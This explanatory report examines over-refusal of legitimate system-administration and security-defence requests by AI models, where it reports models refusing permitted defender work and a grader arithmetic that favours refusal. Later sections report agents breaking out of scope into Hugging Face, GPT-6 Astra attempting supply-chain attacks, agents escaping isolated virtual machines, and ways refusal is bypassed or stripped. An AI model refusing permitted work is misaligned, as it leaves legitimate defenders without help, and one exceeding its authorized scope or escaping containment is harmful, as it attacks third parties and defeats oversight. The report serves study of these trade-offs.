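# Why AI models refuse legitimate system administration and security defence work

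## Why defending a computer system looks like attacking it

People increasingly use large language models, the systems behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for the technical work of running computers, including writing scripts, reading logs and explaining error messages. Much of this work involves security, and an explanation of how a break-in works can help someone prevent or commit one. Both companies therefore train their models to decline requests for help with hacking, and run separate systems that screen users' messages and the models' answers. These measures also block legitimate requests from people doing their jobs, a problem usually called over-refusal.

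The people most exposed to these refusals are system administrators, who keep an organization's servers, accounts and networks running, and security staff. Security staff include blue teams, which defend a system, and red teams, which attack it with permission to test it. Defenders also do incident response, which means finding, stopping and reconstructing a real intrusion. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) lists some of their routine tasks, such as taking malware apart, scanning their own networks for weaknesses, and studying exploits, which are code or steps that use a software flaw to make a system do something it should not allow. These tasks are dual-use, meaning that they serve attackers as well as defenders. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, leading commercial models refused requests from Hugging Face, a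 company that hosts AI models, while it was responding to an intrusion. The company turned instead to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

### Regaining access to a locked server

An administrator leaves a small company, and weeks later a server needs attention. Nobody has the password, so the administrator's successor asks a model how to get into the machine without it.

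A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to a computer system. The company owns the server, so the successor can usually get into it without the lost credential, through either the hardware or the cloud account in which the server runs. The job is finished when the successor has set a new password, confirmed that the server's programs still work, stored the new credential where colleagues can find it and closed the old administrator's account.

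An administrator who is locked out of a server may ask for help getting in without the password. Someone who had stolen the machine or taken over the cloud account would ask for the same thing in nearly the same words. In a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists general IT and cloud administration among the benign uses it does not intend to block, and authentication bypasses and credential theft among "high-risk dual use" activities, which it does intend to block. Getting into a server without its password fits both descriptions.

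### Auditing who holds high privileges

Many organizations control access to their computers through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, groups and permissions. An administrator preparing for an audit wants to know which accounts have full control of the network. Listing the members of the top administrators' group is not enough. According to AdminDroid, which sells software for this kind of work, a user outside that group may still gain high privileges because one group is nested inside another, or because somebody delegated a permission and forgot about it.

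The administrator therefore has to ask who could gain powerful access, as well as who already has it. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management* defines attack paths as chains of vulnerable identities, privileges open to abuse and misconfigured software, and describes the practice of finding and breaking them. A free tool called BloodHound maps these paths. According to ivision's *How We Use BloodHound and How it Can Help Defenders*, it can show which users effectively have top-level administrator access and how an attacker could escalate privileges on the network. The administrator lists the accounts and paths, removes permissions to break those paths, and runs the tool again to check that they are gone.

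An attacker with a foothold in the network would want this map too, and would ask for it in the same terms. SpecterOps' *BloodHound versus Ransomware* (2021) acknowledges that BloodHound's makers designed the free version for offence, but by then the US Department of Homeland Security was recommending it to organizations that wanted to close such paths before an intruder found them.

A request can look safer if it asks only for the repair. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, for example, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) rate the offensive risk as negligible when an administrator asks a model to review a cloud permissions policy and remove unnecessary rights. But an administrator with thousands of accounts must first find out what needs repairing, and that means asking how an attacker could take control.

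### Checking that a patch works

When a software maker announces a flaw and releases a patch, the flaw gets a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and administrators install the patch. Some want proof that it worked, since a server can report the right version number while still running the old code. To test the patch, a defender sets up an isolated copy of the unpatched software and tries to reproduce the flaw before and after applying the patch. If the first attempt succeeds and the second fails, the patch works.

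How much the defender needs for this depends on the flaw. Saebo and colleagues, whose benchmark tests how models handle dual-use requests, distinguish three products of security work. An analysis explains the flaw and where it is in the code. A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger it. An exploit uses it to do something an attacker wants, such as running commands on the machine. For one old flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, the analysis describes faulty error handling, the proof of concept makes PHP crash, and the exploit gives an outsider control of the server.

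A crash is enough to test a patch, so in principle a model could help with the proof of concept and decline to write the exploit. For some flaws, though, the smallest possible demonstration is already most of an attack. Saebo and colleagues had security experts grade proofs of concept on a four-level scale by how little work remained before an attacker could use them, then asked two open-weight models to build exploits with and without a working proof of concept. At the highest level, where the least work remained, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 of 27 tasks without one and 26 of 27 with one. The help a defender asks for can therefore also help an attacker, and it is reasonable for a developer to worry about giving it.

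OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a proof of concept, with the exploit and a page of documentation, for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. OpenAI presents this as a defensive task, meant to confirm a fix in an environment where the user is authorized to work. But the prompt includes none of that context, so an attacker could send it unchanged.

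### What the wording leaves out

In the password case, the two people differ mostly in ownership. In the patch case, they differ in whether they have permission to test and where the finished code will run. In the audit, they differ almost entirely in how they use the map, because the administrator closes the paths it shows while the intruder uses one to attack. The text either leaves out these facts or states them in a form that a model can't check. Ownership is recorded in contracts and invoices, permission may exist only in a manager's email, and the result has not been used yet.

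A user can add an authorization claim, such as "I administer this server", but the model has no proof of it, and attackers can type the same thing. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, conclude that nobody can reliably deduce a user's true intent from the request alone. They wrote two requests to search a cloud account for files whose names suggest passwords or keys, download them and clear the activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

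That example is extreme, since few defenders ever need to clear logs, and the wording of a request sometimes reveals more about intent. A user who announces a plan to extort a hospital, for example, has made their intent clear. Linder and colleagues also treat a request that legitimate users rarely make as a weak sign of bad intent, but they note that many honest administrative jobs come up only once or twice a year. Recovering a lost password is presumably one of them.

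Anthropic also says that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. It expects to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. Both companies now run verified access programs, such as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which check who security professionals are and then refuse fewer of their requests.

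### Two places where a request can stop

The model itself can refuse a request. During pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text, including security manuals and accounts of past attacks. Later training shapes how it responds to people, and the part that teaches it to decline harmful requests is called refusal training. This training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so the model writes a refusal the same way it writes any other answer.

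A request can also fail outside the model, at a safety classifier that screens requests and answers and can block them or send them to another model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and added automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious activity and redirect risky traffic.

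According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifier checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so material the user never typed can trigger them. For example, an administrator may ask a harmless question about a log file from a compromised server, but the intruder's commands in the log could trigger the checks.

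Either layer can err by helping an attacker or by refusing a defender. When a classifier flags a defender's legitimate request as harmful, the error is called a false positive. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes wrongful refusals of defenders and successful attempts to trick a model into harmful help as opposite failures of a single trade-off. Anthropic openly makes this trade-off by having its classifiers block a band of requests that are probably fine, which it calls a safety margin. A wider band catches more attacks but produces more false positives, and Anthropic chose a wider one for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. A classifier that was better at distinguishing attacks from legitimate requests could reduce both errors at once, but moving the boundary of a given classifier reduces one error while increasing the other.

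A legitimate request has to pass both layers, so wrongful refusals add up. As a hypothetical example, if each layer independently stopped 5 percent of legitimate requests, together they would stop nearly 10 percent. The reason for having two layers is that an attacker has to pass both as well.

It can be hard for users to tell whether the model or the developer's service refused a request. Saebo and colleagues distinguished the two by recording policy messages from the service and, independently, telling each model to print a fixed marker whenever it declined for safety reasons. Across seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, filters and switches imposed by the service accounted for 5,586 of 5,614 refusals, or 99.5 percent. This figure needs careful interpretation because each trial ended once the service stopped the request, so the researchers could not tell whether the model itself would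 have refused.

### The forms a refusal takes

The simplest form is a flat refusal. A model's refusal reads something like "I can't help with that", while a classifier's tends to look like a system notice. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reproduces a notice from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that his request "appears to violate our Usage Policy".

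Programs that call a model automatically receive a different reply when a request is blocked. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a blocked request returns as a normal response with a label giving the reason, and that benign security work can also trigger the "cyber" label. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the program receives an error code, and a customer whose traffic crosses certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to the model. On some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs an additional check that can delay the answer, after which the user sees either the rest of the response or the notice "This content can't be shown".

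A flat refusal can also come partway through a task. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, 863 of the 865 refusals on GPT-6 Astra came immediately, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) before a refusal. By then, a model working directly on a server may have changed half of a configuration.

A weakened answer is harder to notice. Campbell and colleagues distinguish a soft refusal, in which the model explains itself or suggests consulting a professional, from degraded assistance, in which it gives general guidance without the details needed to use it. In OpenAI's React example, the weakened answer is fairly generous. The standard GPT-5.5 either flags the request or declines to provide the exploit and offers alternatives, such as a version scanner and rules for searching logs. A verified user gets the working files.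 The scanner would be enough for many administrators, but it cannot show whether the patch stops the attack. Someone new to the field might not realize that anything was missing.

The remaining form is a switch to a less capable model. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Opus 5 or 5.5 as potentially higher-risk offensive work, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Anthropic shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the older model unless the user switches back. If they do, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger another switch. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and may block the request. OpenAI similarly sent flagged GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2.

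Whether a switch amounts to a refusal depends on the task. An administrator resetting a lost password does not need the strongest model available and may lose nothing, but someone reproducing an intricate flaw may well need it. Saebo and colleagues count every switch as a refusal. Campbell and colleagues searched answers for typical refusal phrases, a method that would miss switches and probably some of the vaguer answers too.

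## How refusal training misfires and how developers try to correct it

Developers train a model on examples of requests to answer and requests to decline, and the model generalizes from them to requests the developers didn't anticipate, such as one for help with a locked server. When the model itself wrongly refuses a defender, the cause is usually how it generalized.

### From a written policy to a learned boundary

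According to Linder and colleagues, developers typically start with a detailed written policy for how a model should behave, such as a model specification or a constitution. They then train the model on data derived from that policy, some written by people and some generated by other models. The model learns the policy only through this data, so gaps and ambiguities in the policy tend to reappear in the model's behaviour.

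A policy on security has to separate requests that look similar. Linder and colleagues give a series that begins with a request to scan a private codebase for syntax errors, which has no offensive use. The next asks for a scan for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common weaknesses in web applications. An attacker could use the results but would still have most of the attack left to do. A later request also asks for an exploit for anything the scan finds, and the last asks the model to find vulnerable targets on the internet and run the exploit against them. Few people would object to the scan or defend the last request. The request to write an exploit is harder to classify, because a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, might send it as part of routine work.

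Once the developer has decided where such requests belong, staff or other models produce many examples of each kind, each with a preferred answer. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answers more likely. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a model trained on people's comparisons of answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges the answers against written principles.

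Even a large training set covers only a tiny part of what users will send, so the model has to treat a new request like the examples it most resembles. Developers want this, because if refusals covered only the exact requests in the data, an attacker could get around them by changing a few words. No one wrote down the resulting boundary between requests the model answers and requests it refuses, and developers mostly find out where it is by sending the model test requests.

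### Why harmless requests fall on the wrong side

Campbell and colleagues studied models from 2024. From how refused requests cluster, they infer that models learn a "harm-adjacent" region that also contains defensive requests, though they leave open exactly what the region represents. Several features of the training would likely produce such a region.

One cause of mistaken refusals is a shortage of legitimate counterexamples in the training data. If most training requests that mention credential theft are written as if by attackers, the model is unlikely to learn that incident responders ask about it too. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that a few hundred safety examples made open-weight models much safer, but that with too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that looked like unsafe ones. Counterexamples are presumably scarcer in security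 than elsewhere, since defensive work takes place on confidential systems and companies rarely publish it.

Tests can hide needless refusals from developers. Campbell and colleagues point out that HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, counts every refusal as a success. A developer who relied on it alone could make a model refuse more and more and see its score improve. Other benchmarks, including OR-Bench and FORTRESS, do count needless refusals, so developers can fix this problem by changing how they choose and weigh their tests.

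The grader's penalties matter as well. Suppose that a request gives the model no way to tell who sent it, and that a fraction *p* of the people who send it mean harm. Helping one of them costs a penalty *L*, and refusing an honest user costs a penalty *c*. Refusing is then the better policy whenever

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If the grader penalizes harmful help 20 times as heavily as a needless refusal, the model scores best by refusing any request with more than a 1 in 21 chance (just under 5 percent) of being harmful. That includes a request that 95 out of 100 senders make honestly. Real graders may not use fixed penalties like these, but any grader that penalizes harmful help much more heavily than a needless refusal also pushes the model toward refusing.

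Such a lopsided penalty may be justified. Linder and colleagues observe that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm from hacking, while the benefits of defensive help add up across many users. A grader judging one answer at a time could easily notice the possible disaster and miss the accumulated benefit. The appropriate penalty for harmful help also rises as models improve. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that success on capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking puzzles) rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In the formula above, raising *L* from 20 to 50 times *c* lowers the threshold to about 2 percent, so a developer could have good reason to make a stronger model refuse more defenders than a weaker one did.

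When an administrator and a thief send identical text, the training data can include only one preferred answer, so one of them will be treated wrongly. Linder and colleagues accepted this deliberately when they told the security experts labelling requests to ignore any stated purpose and judge only the technical substance. This stops attackers from getting around the policy with a false explanation, but it also means that a truthful one can't help an honest user.

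Judging each request on its own also cannot catch an attacker who splits an attack into small requests that each look innocent. To stop this through refusal training alone, a developer has to train the model to refuse some of those requests, which are often just what administrators ask for. Linder and colleagues conclude that developers need separate controls that assess requests together.

### How models represent refusal

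Interpretability researchers study how a model works by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the activations of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model they found one direction, a pattern of change in the activations, that was closely tied to refusing. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless instructions too.

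The models tested for that result are several generations old, and later work found a more complicated picture. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues reported in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that several independent directions can control refusal in the same model. Still, the older finding helps explain one aspect of over-refusal. A model can refuse without working through the particular harm its answer would do, because a fairly general internal signal is enough to trigger a refusal.

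*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests where such a signal comes from. The researchers traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed. They found evidence that the model learned about many specific dangers during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected these to a general representation of harmful requests. If security topics work the same way, a question about a stolen password in a log file could activate some of the same mechanisms as a request to steal one. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers did not test defensive work.

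A model may also refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that open-weight models have one internal signal for whether an instruction is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. For some harmless instructions that the models refused, the first signal correctly marked the instruction as harmless. Better training could plausibly correct such cases, since the model already has the information it needs to respond correctly.

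It's much less clear that this would help with requests like the one about the locked server, where the model never receives the deciding fact. These studies also mostly used general-purpose instructions and models far weaker than those defenders use now, so they are better evidence of how refusal can work than of how it works in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

People can strip the refusals out of open-weight models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaints that limiting defenders' access puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models.

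### Pairing harmful examples with harmless ones

The most direct correction is to supply the missing counterexamples. *XSTest* (2023), a well-known test by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, is built on this principle and contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. One of the safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. An administrator might do this several times a day, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" could refuse to explain it.

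Developers can use the same kind of contrast in training. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues built a large training set that included harmful requests, attempts to trick a model into answering them, and harmless requests written to look like either. They found that models trained on the full mixture could refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones, and that the harmless look-alikes were important for this balance.

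Pairs of security requests would take more expertise to write. Linder and colleagues looked for requests that seemed alike but plausibly deserved different treatment, including some that differed only in the operating system or the environment where the work would run. They used these to refine their framework for writing policies, not to train a model, but a developer could use such pairs as training data. Campbell and colleagues suggest feeding over-refusals back into later training and including more of the conversation so that the user's purpose is easier to see.

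Paired examples can only teach differences that appear in the text. They should help a model that confuses killing a process with killing a person, or explaining malware with writing it, but they can't teach it to distinguish requests with identical wording. A developer can add context to each request, such as a help desk ticket, but then the model learns to rely on the ticket, which an attacker can forge.

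### Training a model to reason about the policy

In ordinary refusal training, the model never sees the policy and has to infer it from examples. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a different correction for models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These models learn the text of the policy and practise applying it.

The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers gave a model a request and the relevant part of the policy, and had it write out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which could also read the policy, filtered out the poor attempts. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning, with a grader that could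 read the policy when it scored the answers.

"Deliberative Alignment", a paper from OpenAI, reported that the company's o1 models, which were trained to reason about written safety rules before answering, resisted attempts to trick them more often than earlier models did and also refused fewer harmless requests. This is significant because simply making a model more or less cautious would have improved one of these results and worsened the other. However, the tests covered general safety rather than system administration or security defence specifically, and OpenAI ran them on its own models.

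Reasoning would help administrators mostly when a quick reading of their request is misleading. A model that reasons about a request to disable a security program on a test machine can consider why someone would want this, check the policy and find that it allows the request. But reasoning also makes the content of the policy more important. If the policy requires the model to refuse to provide working exploits to anyone it can't identify, a model that reasons perfectly will always refuse, even when the user owns the server.

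### Rewarding the safest useful answer

OpenAI trained its earlier models to either comply with or refuse requests that might be harmful, so the response depended entirely on how the model classified the request. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to safe completions, a method that trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain the approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025).

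The grader scores the model's answer for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. In a made-up example, an administrator wants to know whether a patch works. A complete exploit might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a bare refusal might score the reverse, so each would get an overall score of 0.1. An answer that explains the flaw and supplies a script to check the installed version might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its overall score would be 0.6, so training would favour it. A refusal can also score higher if the model explains why it is refusing and suggests a safe alternative.

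Safe-completion training makes it less necessary for a model to guess who is asking, because the same partial answer may be acceptable for both an administrator and an attacker. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which was trained this way, with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. Because those models differ in many other ways, they also ran a controlled experiment, training the same starting model by each method. They found that safe-completion training made models more helpful and improved safety, particularly on dual-use requests, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

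OpenAI still uses safe completions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of safe completions on challenging prompts and a separate section on safe completions for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software.

It helps defenders more when a safe answer would still be useful. An administrator asking how an intruder got in can make good use of an explanation and advice on what to look for. Someone testing a patch, as in OpenAI's React example, may need the exploit itself. A test that counts only flat refusals would probably show progress in both cases, even though the person testing the patch still can't finish the job.

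### Separate models with a lower refusal boundary

Some defenders need help that OpenAI does not want to give everyone. In December 2025 the company said it trained models to steer away from harmful requests while staying useful for education and defence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In 2026 it began releasing separate versions for vetted security professionals. TechRadar's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes the first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, as a variant of GPT-5.4 that refuses less readily and adds the ability to reverse engineer software, that is, to work out what a program does without its source code.

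The best evidence that such training matters came in August 2026 with a later version, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5 percent of a set of advanced security requests. Sol answered 2 percent when approved defenders used it through Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's verified access program, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 percent.

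Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, says that Daybreak Blue removes the separate screening of cybersecurity requests but leaves the model unchanged, while OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. If that is right, removing the screening accounted for half a percentage point, and training accounted for nearly all the rest.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Saebo and colleagues that the service imposed nearly all of the refusals they recorded. But their trials ended once the service stepped in, and judging by the figures for Sol, the model might have refused almost all of the most advanced requests anyway. This is only a plausible reading, because the two sets of requests were different. It implies that exempting a defender from a classifier may change very little.

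In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model to be more conservative with users flagged as potentially high risk, and to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from them. A single model can therefore refuse different requests depending on what the developer tells it about the user. In principle, OpenAI could use the same technique to make a model more permissive with users it has verified, but it has so far kept separate models for the most sensitive work.

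Lowering the refusal boundary could lead the model to help anyone who gets access to it, including attackers. When the model works as an agent, its readiness to write and run exploits may also lead it to use them on systems that its user never asked it to touch.

### GPT-6 Cyber and training to stay in scope

In July 2026, agents running in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a task OpenAI had assigned them. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face respond to this intrusion. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company, and doing so took them outside their scope, the set of systems a security tester has permission to attack.

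OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) describes a model trained to find and test exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra, available at first only to selected customers. OpenAI wants it to do the offensive work a user has authorized and nothing beyond that, which is a different goal from simply making the model refuse less.

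ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra, used through Daybreak Blue, refused all of them. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, because it could not get an exploit to work remotely. If one failure amounts to 5 percent, the test has only about 20 tasks. It therefore shows a large difference in refusals between the two models, but gives at best a rough idea of how often GPT-6 Cyber would refuse in ordinary use.

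Astra scored zero on this test because it never attempted it, so the score doesn't measure its skill. OpenAI separated refusal from skill in other tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the company said that GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. On a test of finding weaknesses in websites, for instance, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 percent and Astra 32 percent.

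Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that an outside comparison by the security company Irregular found a smaller gap. Irregular judged GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges. Much of what customers gain from GPT-6 Cyber may therefore be its willingness to do work that Astra refuses.

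That willingness can be very useful. In OpenAI's tests on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same testing system. The gap between GPT-6 Cyber's reproductions and exploits suggests that reproducing a flaw, which is often all an administrator needs to test a patch, is still easier than exploiting it, even for a model that has learned to do both. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers, along with proposed patches.

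OpenAI tested whether the model stays in scope using ExploitGym Honeypot. The original ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded on 48.5 percent of its tasks, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In the honeypot version, the model has a hard task, and OpenAI has deliberately made the services around its target easy to break into. Attacking any of them counts as a violation. The design is sensible because an agent has most reason to stray when a forbidden route is easier than the permitted one.

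| | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a scope violation, without safety instructions | 5.51% | 0.07% |
| Runs with a scope violation, with safety instructions | not reported | 0% |

The improvement is nearly eightyfold, and it came with a very low refusal rate. GPT-6 Cyber did very well on scope, at least on this test. It should have done worse than more cautious models if a model could stay out of trouble only by refusing a lot.

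There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, and according to Riley, the honeypot test draws on the same incident. A model that has practised on a similar situation may do better in the test than it would in an unfamiliar network. Second, a rate of zero means only that nobody observed a violation. For example, seeing none in 1,000 graded runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

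It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the training specific to GPT-6 Cyber. The two models in the table were built on different parent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had already described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with Astra would better show the effect of the additional training.

Independent tests of Astra were less reassuring. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the tests found scope violations and gaps in monitoring, and that Astra attempted supply chain attacks against open-source maintainers. Such attacks compromise software that the real target relies on. The findings are about Astra, but GPT-6 Cyber is a version of it, so they are a reason not to assume that GPT-6 Cyber's honeypot score would carry over to other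 situations.

In addition to the training, OpenAI recommends that customers run GPT-6 Cyber in an isolated environment, review its actions and keep a person in charge of high-risk work. Isolation alone may not be enough. In OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers.

For defenders, the main limitation of scope training is that the user supplies the scope. The training should keep the model from attacking servers that a penetration tester hasn't listed, but a model that respects its scope perfectly will also attack other people's servers if a thief lists them. Neither RemoteExploitBench nor the honeypot measures whether GPT-6 Cyber can tell these two users apart, and it often couldn't from the wording of their requests alone. OpenAI therefore has to establish who users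 are before giving them the model.

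## How often models refuse defenders

Most figures on refusals come from requests that researchers wrote for a test. For a study published in March 2026, Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI collected 2,390 requests that were closer to real work. The requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American event in which student blue teams keep live systems running while professional red teams attack them. Everyone who made a request had permission to do the work, so the study treats every refusal as a mistake.

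### Requests from a student competition

Each request was a single message with no earlier conversation. The requests went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. A program then searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm unable to".

The program counted 291 refusals, or 12.2 percent of replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. These rates are consistent with about 800 replies from each model, but the paper doesn't make clear whether all three models received the same requests. If they did, the comparison is fair, but the data contain only about 800 different requests. Otherwise, part of the gap may reflect what students chose to ask each model.

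The rates varied more by task. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3 percent of requests about malware analysis, 22.7 percent about vulnerability assessment and 18.9 percent about incident response, but none about log analysis.

Credential management was also a category. Campbell and colleagues don't list it among the four with the highest refusal rates, so its rate was presumably below 18.9 percent. That may understate how often models refused students' password requests. The program that sorted requests checked for each category's keywords in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. It checked for "breach" before "password", so it would count a request to reset passwords after a breach as incident response.

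Campbell adds in a blog post on the study that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage already under way, but gives no figure. The paper also describes a test of whether teams that met more refusals did worse in the competition, but doesn't report the result.

### Requests that contain attack words

Campbell and colleagues also compared refusal rates by vocabulary. They listed 11 words common in descriptions of attacks, including "exploit", "bypass", "payload" (the code an attack delivers) and "C2" (command and control, the channel through which an intruder directs hacked machines). They did not count the "shell" in PowerShell, an ordinary Windows administration tool. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained at least one of the words and 11.2 percent of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

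The models refused requests containing attack words much more often, but there were few such requests, so the words can explain only a small part of the refusals that students met. Given the two rates, the overall refusal rate of 12.2 percent implies that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack word. The models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, nearly nine in ten, were of requests with none of the words.

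The wording itself may not have caused the difference, either. The requests were not matched pairs, although the paper calls the two groups "semantically equivalent". Students wrote them for different jobs, and a student who types "payload" is more likely to want attack code than one who asks about a firewall rule. A model might refuse the first student's request however it was worded.

In one of the requests in the data, a student wanted a program for a competition try-out that would try default passwords on every web application on the network every five seconds. Llama refused. The student's purpose was legitimate, but the request contains none of the 11 words and the program would work just as well on somebody else's network, so it's hard to call the refusal a reaction to vocabulary.

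To isolate the effect of a word, researchers would have to replace it in a request, change nothing else and see whether the answer changed. Campbell and colleagues say in their paper's appendix that they did this. However, the rewriting instructions printed there tell a model to remove authorization claims and keep any offensive terms. The experiment therefore tests the effect of saying that the work is authorized (they found more refusals when requests said so), not the effect of attack words.

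*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) contains 47 matched sets of three biology research requests. The requests in each set share the same framing but range in risk from benign to dual-use, so a difference in refusals within a set is much easier to attribute to risk. A security version could hold the risk constant and vary the wording to test whether words like "payload" cause refusals.

### Predicting refusals from the text

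Campbell and colleagues also used classifiers to investigate what the models were reacting to. They converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then trained the classifiers to predict refusals from the embeddings, or from simpler features, and tested them on requests left out of the training.

They scored the classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

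| What the classifier knew about each request | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding and the researchers' labels | 0.842 |
| Embedding only | 0.827 |
| The researchers' labels only | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack words and authorization claims | 0.572 |
| Task category | 0.569 |

The paper reads these results as evidence that models refuse requests that resemble harmful content in meaning, and that they do not simply match keywords. The conclusion may well be right, but the low score for keywords is weaker support for it than it looks. By the same arithmetic as before, about 12.4 percent of refused requests contained an attack word, compared with about 3.9 percent of answered ones. A classifier that knows only whether a word is present can rank the requests with a word above those without, and has to guess among the rest. Its AUC would be

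0.5 + (0.124 − 0.039) / 2 ≈ 0.54.

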